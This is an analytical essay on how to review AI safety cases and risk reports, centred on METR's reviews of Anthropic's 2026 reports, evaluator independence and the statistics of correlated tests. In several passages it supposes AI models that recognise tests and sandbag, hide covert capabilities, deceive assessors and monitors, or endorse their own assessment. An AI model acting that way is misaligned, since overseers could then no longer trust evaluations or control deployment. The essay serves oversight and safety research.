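In the last row the assessment has a likelihood ratio of 1, and all the testing has achieved nothing.

METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and explained in an appendix how its two reviews differed. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later version. For the second review, METR had five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public text, a draft of the internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also had its own evidence, including measurements of the model's time horizon (the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability). These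 measurements could contradict Anthropic's account of the model's abilities.

METR tested another part of the argument directly. In March 2026, one of its staff members spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. METR reports that this turned up several novel vulnerabilities. Reviewers would not have found them by reading a claim that the monitoring works.

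### The argument of August 2026

The newest report with public reviews is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The 186-page report covers the company's models up to 15 July, including an internal model, "Model 2", that was slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. Sabotage now falls under misalignment in high-stakes settings. The report's top claim is that the risk of catastrophe from such misalignment is low, and it supports this with eight numbered claims.

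Most of the argument is about how much there is to fear from each kind of misalignment and whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Misalignment is pervasive if it affects a model's behaviour generally, and context-dependent if it appears only in particular circumstances.

| Kind of misalignment | How much there is to fear | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
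| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |

The other three claims apply more widely. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways harm could arise. Claim 8 is that deliberately engineered misalignment poses little risk.

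Claim 5 has four parts. Anthropic considers safeguards likely to prevent catastrophe from reversible threats inside the company, irreversible threats inside the company, and diffuse sandbagging. In diffuse sandbagging, a model does slightly worse work across many tasks instead of committing one identifiable act. For use outside the company, Anthropic claims only that safeguards are somewhat likely to work, but it also thinks catastrophe is less likely to start there.

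Claim 3 shows best how the argument combines evidence. Its conclusion is stronger than any of the four subclaims below it.

| Evidence | Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training these particular models received | Somewhat unlikely |
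| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |
| All four together | Very unlikely |

This is legitimate if the four lines of evidence are reasonably independent. Suppose that each starts from even odds, that "unlikely" means odds of 1 to 9 and that "somewhat unlikely" means odds of 1 to 3. (These values are for illustration and are not Anthropic's.) If the four are conditionally independent, the combined odds are

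1/9 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/9 = 1/729

which is a probability of about 0.14%. If the weaker lines merely repeat the strongest one, the probability is still 10%. "Very unlikely" might describe the first figure but hardly the second, so the step from the subclaims to Claim 3 needs a sideclaim about how far they overlap.

The first and fourth lines of evidence probably overlap somewhat, because Anthropic judged its earlier models safe partly by assessing them. A flaw shared by the old and new assessments would affect both lines. Heavy use of the earlier models provides a partial check, but it would not reveal misalignment that stays hidden in ordinary use as well as in assessments.

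### Assumptions that several branches share

Anthropic lists four main limitations of the argument, and three of them affect more than one branch.

Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If a model behaves well because it has noticed a test, the alignment assessment is less informative. The same problem could have affected the assessments of earlier models. It could also affect Claim 2, because testing is one way to discover misalignment.

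Another is that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic thinks. If Claim 1 is wrong, a model is more likely to have deceived the assessment under Claim 3 and more likely to get past the safeguards under Claims 5 and 6. The third is that capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, which would make experience with smaller models a poor guide to larger ones. (The remaining limitation, that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected, mainly concerns Claim 4.)

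An argument graph can show these doubts as separate defeaters attached to separate claims, and a reader may count the claims as several layers of protection. A Bayesian network would have one variable for covert capabilities, with arrows to both the assessment result and the safeguards' performance, so the layers would tend to fail together.

This affects how Claims 3 and 6 combine. The chance of catastrophe from pervasive misalignment depends on the chance that it exists multiplied by the chance that the safeguards fail *given that it exists and the assessment missed it*. A model that has deceived its assessors is probably better than average at deceiving monitors. If safeguards would stop 90% of misaligned models in general but only 50% of those that had passed the assessment, using the general figure would understate the remaining risk fivefold. Anthropic's wording partly allows for this,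 since it describes safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to work against pervasive misalignment but "likely" to work against the other kinds. But the argument for Claim 6 is less than a page long, compared with about ten pages for Claim 5. Much of what Claim 5 establishes about the safeguards also applies to Claim 6, but the assumption that the model is worse at hiding does not.

The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. The review may catch errors of reasoning, but it is weak evidence about misalignment, because a model with hidden aims would have a reason to approve the argument that it has none.

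### Likelihood in words

Anthropic grades its claims in words, from "very unlikely" to "likely", and the overall risk as "very low" or "low". "Very unlikely" describes a probability, while "expected harm is low" combines probability with severity, and a reader cannot multiply one grade by the other.

Verbal ratings also make changes in risk hard to interpret. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" in its February report to "low" in August, adding that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". A reader can't tell whether Anthropic thought the risk had grown by a tenth or tenfold. In the Dutch experiments with forensic reports, experts and judges attached very different numbers to the same verbal scale, and there is no reason to think readers of risk reports do better. But Anthropic probably doesn't have the evidence to support a figure such as the 1 in ten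 million in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. Giving a numerical range for each word would be a reasonable compromise.

Another rating changed because a fact turned out to be wrong. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that detect dangerous requests. The company retroactively changed its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk. Analyzing the structure of an argument would not have exposed the gap, because finding it required checking whether the filters were running.

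### What METR accepted and disputed

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review of the eight-claim argument as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. A reviewer with only the report can judge whether the conclusions follow from the evidence Anthropic describes, but cannot independently check that the description is accurate and omits nothing important.

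METR's most specific disagreements concern another part of the reports, which covers the risk that AI will automate AI research and development and so speed up progress dangerously. In May, METR (2026) concluded that this section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it considered the section's survey evidence weak. Anthropic prepared changes, and METR published an updated review that anticipated them. Part of the argument relied on evidence that was not in the public version, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

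METR had a private version of the August report and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The public and private versions differed in emphasis. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested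 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public sentence literally agreed with its central estimate, but it was misleading because a reader would assume the figure was comfortably below 2 and would not guess that the company considered a higher one plausible. If an estimate of 1.97 were equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that the true factor exceeded 2 would be close to one half unless the margin of error was tiny. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which lowers that chance but does not make it negligible. METR could identify the problem because there was a number to check, whereas nobody could check the difference between "low" and "very low" in the same way.

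On the same day, METR published its own study of the question, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the METR staff involved judged that a roughly twofold acceleration on well-specified tasks was likely. Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed, in general terms, which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

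Outsiders who disagree with METR's interpretation therefore can't work out their own. Anthropic had declined to give a UK House of Commons committee the full version because publication might help other developers. In a letter dated 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chair replied that this was no reason to refuse a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December.

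### Who may publish, redact and delay

METR's terms with Anthropic changed in the autumn. Jurkovic and colleagues worked under an earlier agreement, which let Anthropic veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but they did not change their conclusions during the publication process.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the new terms on 15 October. A METR team now has access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic can require narrow redactions. It cannot veto what the team publishes, which Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also reports. METR may say when Anthropic has redacted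 material and whether a finding depends significantly on it. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November, announcing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

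| Arrangement | Access | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the misalignment section, Anthropic | The internal risk report | Could veto the review or redact any part |
| METR's embedded team, Anthropic | Like an employee's | Can require narrow redactions but cannot veto |
| Four embedded assessors, OpenAI | Within an agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

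A right to request a delay is weaker than a right to impose one, but a delay can matter as much as a redaction because criticism published after a model's release cannot affect the decision to release it.

A veto weakens published reviews as evidence mainly because it can keep unfavourable ones hidden. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of sound arguments and 30% of unsound ones. One favourable review then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If a company could commission three independent reviews and publish only one that approved, it would have a favourable review to show 99.9% of the time for a sound argument and 66% of the time for an unsound one, and the ratio would fall to about 1.5. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, and it released METR's criticisms along with METR's agreement. But a reader can rule it out only by knowing how many reviews took place. The same problem applies to METR's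 *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, because a company could have withdrawn without a public announcement.

Independence also depends on money. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that companies have given it free access to models. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, so it doesn't need a developer's money, but it still needs access to models, which a developer can decline to renew.

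### Risk reports or safety cases

Bowman's talk calls the pilot a safety case, but Anthropic calls the documents risk reports. Some researchers think the difference is important. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in his essay *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025) that companies should publish an open assessment of the risk and of the biggest problems with how they handle it. A safety case has to conclude that the system is safe enough, which gives its author a reason to select favourable evidence and leaves little room for a company to admit that the risk is substantial.

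Anthropic's August report has features of both. Its eight claims all support one conclusion, as in a safety case, but Anthropic also lists ways the argument could fail, and it raised its own rating rather than defend the old one. Still, calling a document a risk report gives limited protection against advocacy. The phrase "Not yet by a factor of 2" appeared in a risk report, and METR found the problem because it could compare that report with the private version.

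Greenblatt's proposal gives up an advantage of safety cases. When a safety case fails, the system counts as unsafe, but a company can publish a risk report that rates the danger as high and carry on as before. OpenAI connects the argument to a decision. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Anthropic's report instead covers every model up to a fixed date and appeared a month after that date.

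*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises research on AI safety cases from a safety engineering perspective, for adopting the vocabulary of safety assurance while neglecting its established practice. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, engineers identify the hazards of the whole system, including the people who operate it, before they argue that each hazard is under control. The nearest equivalent to a complete list of hazards in Anthropic's argument is Claim 7, that the threat modelling is sufficient, which takes up about two pages. If Claim 7 is wrong, the risk could be high even if the other seven claims are true.

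Developers can meet both objections by using both forms. They could base the decision to deploy a model on a safety case, supported by hazard analysis and checked by a reviewer who can say no, and publish a risk report that includes the evidence against their own conclusion. The reviewer would need access to both documents. METR's most useful finding about the August report came from comparing what Anthropic had written internally with what it had written for outsiders.

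## What carries over from the courts to AI safety review

METR noticed the difference between Anthropic's public and private wording because it could read both versions. Several faults in the court cases also came to light because someone with a reason to look obtained the underlying records. Sally Clark's supporters found the bacterial test results in hospital records, and a defence adviser found the shoe-mark formula in the examiner's working papers. AI safety reviewers should expect similar faults, but a safety review has a different purpose from a trial and lacks some of its protections.

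### Faults that recur

Overlooked dependence between pieces of evidence distorted more of the court calculations than any other fault. The prosecutor in *Collins* counted a beard and a moustache separately, Meadow squared a cot death rate, and Alkemade multiplied likelihood ratios as if all his evidence were independent. AI developers are at least as exposed to this mistake, because one team may have run all the tests on a model with the same prompts and tools. But developers can sometimes measure the dependence. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists "model organisms" as an example of an evaluation method. These are models that researchers deliberately give a harmful trait so they can study it. A developer could train such models to have a dangerous ability and hide it,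 then count how often two tests both miss it. Real models may hide an ability differently, so the count would be only a guide, but it would provide some data on dependence, which the prosecution in *R v Clark* did not offer.

Any safety case risks omitting alternatives, because its author sets out to support one claim. The cyber template lists rival explanations for a low test score as defeaters, but a safety case can include only the explanations somebody thinks of. In *Clark*, the lawyers argued about cot death and murder while the evidence of an infection lay in a file. A safety reviewer's job is harder because it involves imagining harms that have not happened yet.

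Ryder left his shoe-mark formula out of his report because that was normal practice at his laboratory, which is a poor reason. AI developers have better reasons for secrecy, since the details of a test for dangerous knowledge could help an attacker, and research methods could help a competitor. In court, an expert for the other side can examine the material. The nearest equivalent for AI is a regulator or outside reviewer who reads the evidence in confidence, and this protects the public only if that reader has the time and skill to check it. Buhl and colleagues write that one of the main challenges for developers and regulators is building enough capacity to review safety cases.

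The objection that an expert is doing the judge's job applies to AI in a narrower form. Mackor quotes a forensic expert who told an Amsterdam court in 2021 that the Netherlands Forensic Institute never estimates prior odds because it never has all the information in a case. An AI developer, by contrast, knows more about its model than any regulator does, so it would make little sense to stop it from estimating the overall risk. But it has no special expertise in how much risk other people should have to bear, so somebody else should decide whether the risk is tolerable. That person should treat the developer's estimate as advocacy, since the developer has a financial interest in the answer.

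### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can fail badly even if nobody makes a mistake in probability. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case that an independent adviser had signed off. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an inquiry into the loss, and the UK government published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

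According to *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the most likely cause of the fire was fuel that overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. The manufacturers had created the danger in stages, by fitting the duct in about 1969, extending the system in about 1979 and adding permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The best opportunity to notice it was the safety case, which three organisations worked on between 2001 and 2005. The safety case even listed the fire hazard, as H73.

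| Organisation | Its part in the safety case | What Haddon-Cave found |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Wrote the first two phases | It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and did not tell its customer how many |
| Ministry of Defence project team | Accepted that work and wrote the third phase | It did not read the reports carefully, and later rated H73 "Tolerable" |
| QinetiQ | Independent adviser | It signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports |

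The project team and QinetiQ relied on what BAE Systems told them, like a witness who repeats another's statement, so the three organisations did not provide three independent checks. QinetiQ had not read the reports and was about as likely to sign off a bad safety case as a good one, which gives its signature a likelihood ratio of about 1.

Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose the fleet had a 1 in 50 chance of a catastrophic fire each year. It would still have had a 55% chance of going 30 years without one, so the record would favour a fleet with no such risk by a ratio of less than 2. Conditions had also changed. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how the aircraft were ageing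 and how the air force used them more heavily from the late 1990s. AI developers who cite their experience with earlier models should allow for both problems.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose a rule that would have stopped the Nimrod safety case before any calculation, because 40% of its hazards were still open. Assessors list every remaining doubt and accept a doubt only if they can show that the risk of having misjudged it is below a set threshold. They also count the minor doubts, because ten might be acceptable when a hundred would not be.

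Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that people would focus on managing risk instead of assuming safety. Greenblatt's proposal for AI risk reports has a similar aim. However, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases, and a new name would not have made QinetiQ read the reports. The inquiry also led to an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, which addressed that problem more directly. Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement organisation, counts the regulator's creation among the inquiry's most significant outcomes.

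Haddon-Cave also wanted the people who fly and maintain aircraft to have a major role in writing the safety case. Nobody at the Nimrod's home base had taken part, and very few there knew the document existed. At an AI company, the equivalents are the engineers who run the monitoring and filters. They are better placed than a risk analyst to notice a fault such as the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers.

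The Nimrod safety case also came too late, more than 30 years after the original design. Haddon-Cave agrees with two safety engineers that reconstructing the argument the designers should have written is counterproductive. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* makes a related criticism of AI safety cases, which mostly argue that a finished model is safe because tests have found no serious problem. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence.

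### How a safety review differs from a trial

Some of the courts' objections depend on features of a trial that a safety review does not share.

| | Criminal trial | AI safety review |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Jurors or professional judges | Specialists, who advise a board or regulator |
| Question | Did the defendant commit a past act? | Is future harm unlikely enough? |
| Opposition | The defence challenges the prosecution | Usually nobody has the job of opposing the developer |
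| Standard | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | A tolerable level of risk |
| Later changes | An appeal | Revision whenever the evidence changes |
| What the tests examine | Mostly traces, which cannot react to a test | A model that may recognise a test |

The English court in *R v Adams* worried mainly that jurors would be confused. That worry is less serious when the reader is a specialist who can take weeks and question the developer. Reviewers may disagree about the numbers, as twelve jurors would, but this is no longer a problem because a regulator can report a range. Specialists can still make errors, though, since most of the forensic experts in the Dutch experiment also committed the prosecutor's fallacy. And the board of directors that makes the final decision may understand probability no better than a jury does.

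Lord Justice Toulson's objection to assigning a probability to a past event does not apply to future harm. The complaint about poor data in *R v T* applies more strongly to AI, though. The forensic laboratory had thousands of shoes to count, but there is no large population of similar AI models from which to calculate how often they cause catastrophes. A regulator has one advantage because a safety case contains smaller predictions that can later be checked, such as how quickly monitoring will detect an attack. Developers who sign the EU code must include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The European Commission gives the historical accuracy of similar assessments as an example of what this margin should take into account.

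AI safety review lacks an opposing party, and that is a serious loss. Defence experts and advisers found some of the errors in the English cases, and Prakken found many of Alkemade's. Haddon-Cave commends the safety engineer Tim Kelly's advice that a safety case needs somebody with the skill to write it and somebody with the skill to challenge it. Kelly thought the challenger was too often missing. An outside reviewer can partly fill the gap, but one who needs the company's permission for future access is in a weaker position than a defence lawyer. A regulator could instead appoint someone to argue against release and give that person the same evidence.

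Tribe's objection to openly accepting a chance of error is much weaker for safety cases, because engineers routinely state how much risk they will tolerate. The right threshold depends on the stakes. If releasing a dangerous model would do nine times as much harm as releasing a harmless one would do good, release is worthwhile on average only when the probability that the model is dangerous is below 10%. If the harm would be 99 times as great as the good, the limit is 1%. The 95% threshold that Fenton and colleagues used for conviction could be far too low for a claim that a model is safe.

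Courts exclude some weak evidence of guilt to protect defendants from jurors who might overvalue it. In AI safety review, doubt counts against the developer, who has to show that the model is safe. A regulator therefore has good reason to admit weak evidence of danger and give it little weight.

A safety decision is easier to revise than a verdict. More than three years passed between Clark's conviction and the judgment that quashed it. A regulator or board can allow a limited release, watch what happens and change its mind, so fairly weak evidence may be enough for a step that is easy to reverse, but not for one that nobody can undo. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep a copy, so the developer can't recall them.

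The courts' objection to assuming, without proof, that pieces of evidence are independent becomes much stronger if a model can recognise tests. Blood does not change its DNA profile when it reaches a laboratory, but a model could detect that it is being evaluated and underperform, which the European Commission counts as deception. Witnesses also lie, but courts can often check their testimony against traces and records that the witnesses did not produce. Much of the evidence about a model's abilities is the model's own behaviour, so one successful deception could spoil every test at once.

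### Who must submit a safety argument and who may reject it

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter of the code of practice applies only to this small group. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a developer has complied with the Act.

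Before releasing such a model in the EU, a company that has signed the code must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how the company decided to proceed. The company must send it unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The full report may arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith and the company has sent an interim version containing the justification. The company must update the report if something seriously undermines the justification, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models.

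The European Commission lets developers express their risk estimates as numbers or in words such as "moderate". Words like these can be misunderstood outside courtrooms too. Bloomfield and Rushby write that different interpretations of "fair chance" contributed to the failure of the American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961.

Under the code, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable and can release the model without waiting for the AI Office's approval. But the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions. If these are not enough, it can demand information, access to the model or measures to reduce the risk, and can ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also impose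 fines, which Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If a company offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The AI Office can therefore in effect reject a safety argument, but perhaps only after the public has begun to use the model.

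California's SB 53, as the governor signed it in September 2025, relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of such models. The law does not require a state official to approve the argument before release, though the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

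### How to read a safety case

A regulator that can reject a safety argument should look early for the mistakes that could change the answer most. The court cases and the research on safety cases suggest six steps, although nobody has tested them as a set.

1. Fix the claim and its rivals. Write down which model, use, harm and period the claim covers, and what could be true instead. Alkemade's 99.7% answered an easier question than the one before the court. Similarly, evidence that a model is safe for the public to use with filters does not show that it is safe for the company's staff to use without them.

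2. Find the shared assumptions. For each pair of tests or safeguards, ask which single failure would defeat both. The argument graph may not show it, as with the faulty specification in the software example from Bloomfield and Rushby.

3. Ask for the data and the method. Start with the unresolved items, which would have exposed the Nimrod safety case. Then look at raw results as well as summaries. Developers who sign the EU code must supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Some claims also need a physical or technical check. Haddon-Cave repeats a former railway inspector's complaint that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" without checking what was happening on the ground.

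4. Vary the structure before the numbers. The structure includes the choice of variables, the connections between them and the rule for combining subclaims. If nobody knows whether two lines of evidence are correlated, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend calculating the result under each possibility. If the decision is the same every time, there is no need to settle the question. If experts disagree about what causes what, the reviewer can keep a separate model for each account, as Neil and colleagues do for the two sides in a trial.

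5. Have a second team model the case independently. Its members should receive the evidence but not the first team's graph. Mackor thinks that there is no single correct network for a case, so the main purpose is to discover where the teams disagree and why. Agreement is weaker evidence if both teams depend on the developer's selection of evidence, because both would then miss whatever the developer left out.

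6. Record the decision separately from the calculation. State who decided, how much risk they accepted, how far they relied on the number and what would make them reconsider. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby use this as an example of numbers suppressing judgment. A separate record would show that managers had heard a warning and why they overruled it.

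Two full models may be too expensive for a small regulator. Marjan Sjerps, a forensic statistician whom Mackor quotes, suggests a simpler check for judges, which is to deliberate as usual and then make a very rough calculation using only the most important evidence. The method is informally called "Bayes on a beer mat" in Dutch. A reviewer could do the same after reading a safety case, as long as the rough calculation still includes any important dependence.

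### Two tests and one shared failure

An invented example shows why the structure comes before the numbers. A developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. The rival hypothesis is that the model has it. The developer runs two tests, and neither finds the ability.

Each test has a 0.95 probability of a negative result if the model lacks the ability, and 0.19 if the model has it. One negative result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.19, or 5, in favour of safety. If the tests are conditionally independent, two negative results have a combined ratio of 5 × 5 = 25. If the odds were even before testing, the probability that the model is safe rises to 96%.

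When the reviewer looks for shared assumptions, it turns out that both tests used the same prompts and tools to elicit the model's best performance. Suppose there is a 15% chance that this method fails completely on a dangerous model, so that both tests miss the ability. Each test must still miss 19% of dangerous models overall. If *m* is the chance that a test misses the ability when the shared method works, then

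0.15 + 0.85 × m = 0.19

so *m* is about 0.047. If the tests are otherwise independent, the probability that both miss a dangerous model is

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.047² ≈ 0.152

A safe model tests negative on both with probability 0.95², or 0.9025. The joint likelihood ratio is 0.9025 ÷ 0.152, or about 5.9, and the probability that the model is safe is 86%. The probability that it is dangerous has risen from about 4% to 14%, although each test's error rates have not changed. If the tests were independent, each would have to miss 39% of dangerous models, about twice as many as it does now, to weaken the evidence this much.

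The reviewer can vary the chance of a shared failure while keeping each test's overall miss rate at 19%.

| Chance that one shared failure defeats both tests | Joint likelihood ratio | Probability that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 96% |
| 5% | 12.8 | 93% |
| 10% | 8.3 | 89% |
| 15% | 5.9 | 86% |
| 19% | 4.75 | 83% |

A third test with the same prompts and tools would not help, because another negative result would slightly lower the joint ratio, to 5.7. A dangerous model that has passed two tests almost certainly passed them because of the shared failure, so it has about a 99% chance of passing the third, while a safe model has only a 95% chance. A test would help if a different team elicited the model's abilities by a method that fails independently of the first. If that test also had a ratio of 5, a negative result would raise the joint ratio to about 30 and the probability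 of safety to 97%.

The developer could supply data on the 15% by running both tests on 100 models deliberately given the ability. If each test misses 19 models and the tests are independent, both should miss about 4 of the same ones. An overlap of about 15 would show that the tests are not independent. A second team might still object that the real model may recognise tests and underperform. In that case, even a new team with new prompts might not provide an independent test, and the reviewer would need other evidence, such as how the model behaves in ordinary use.

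The decision depends on the stakes as well as the calculation. With a 10% limit on the probability of danger, the model passes if the tests are independent and fails if they share the 15% failure. With a 1% limit, it fails either way, so the reviewer can refuse release without settling whether the tests are independent. The record should therefore include the 86%, the assumption about the shared failure, and the limit the decision-maker chose.
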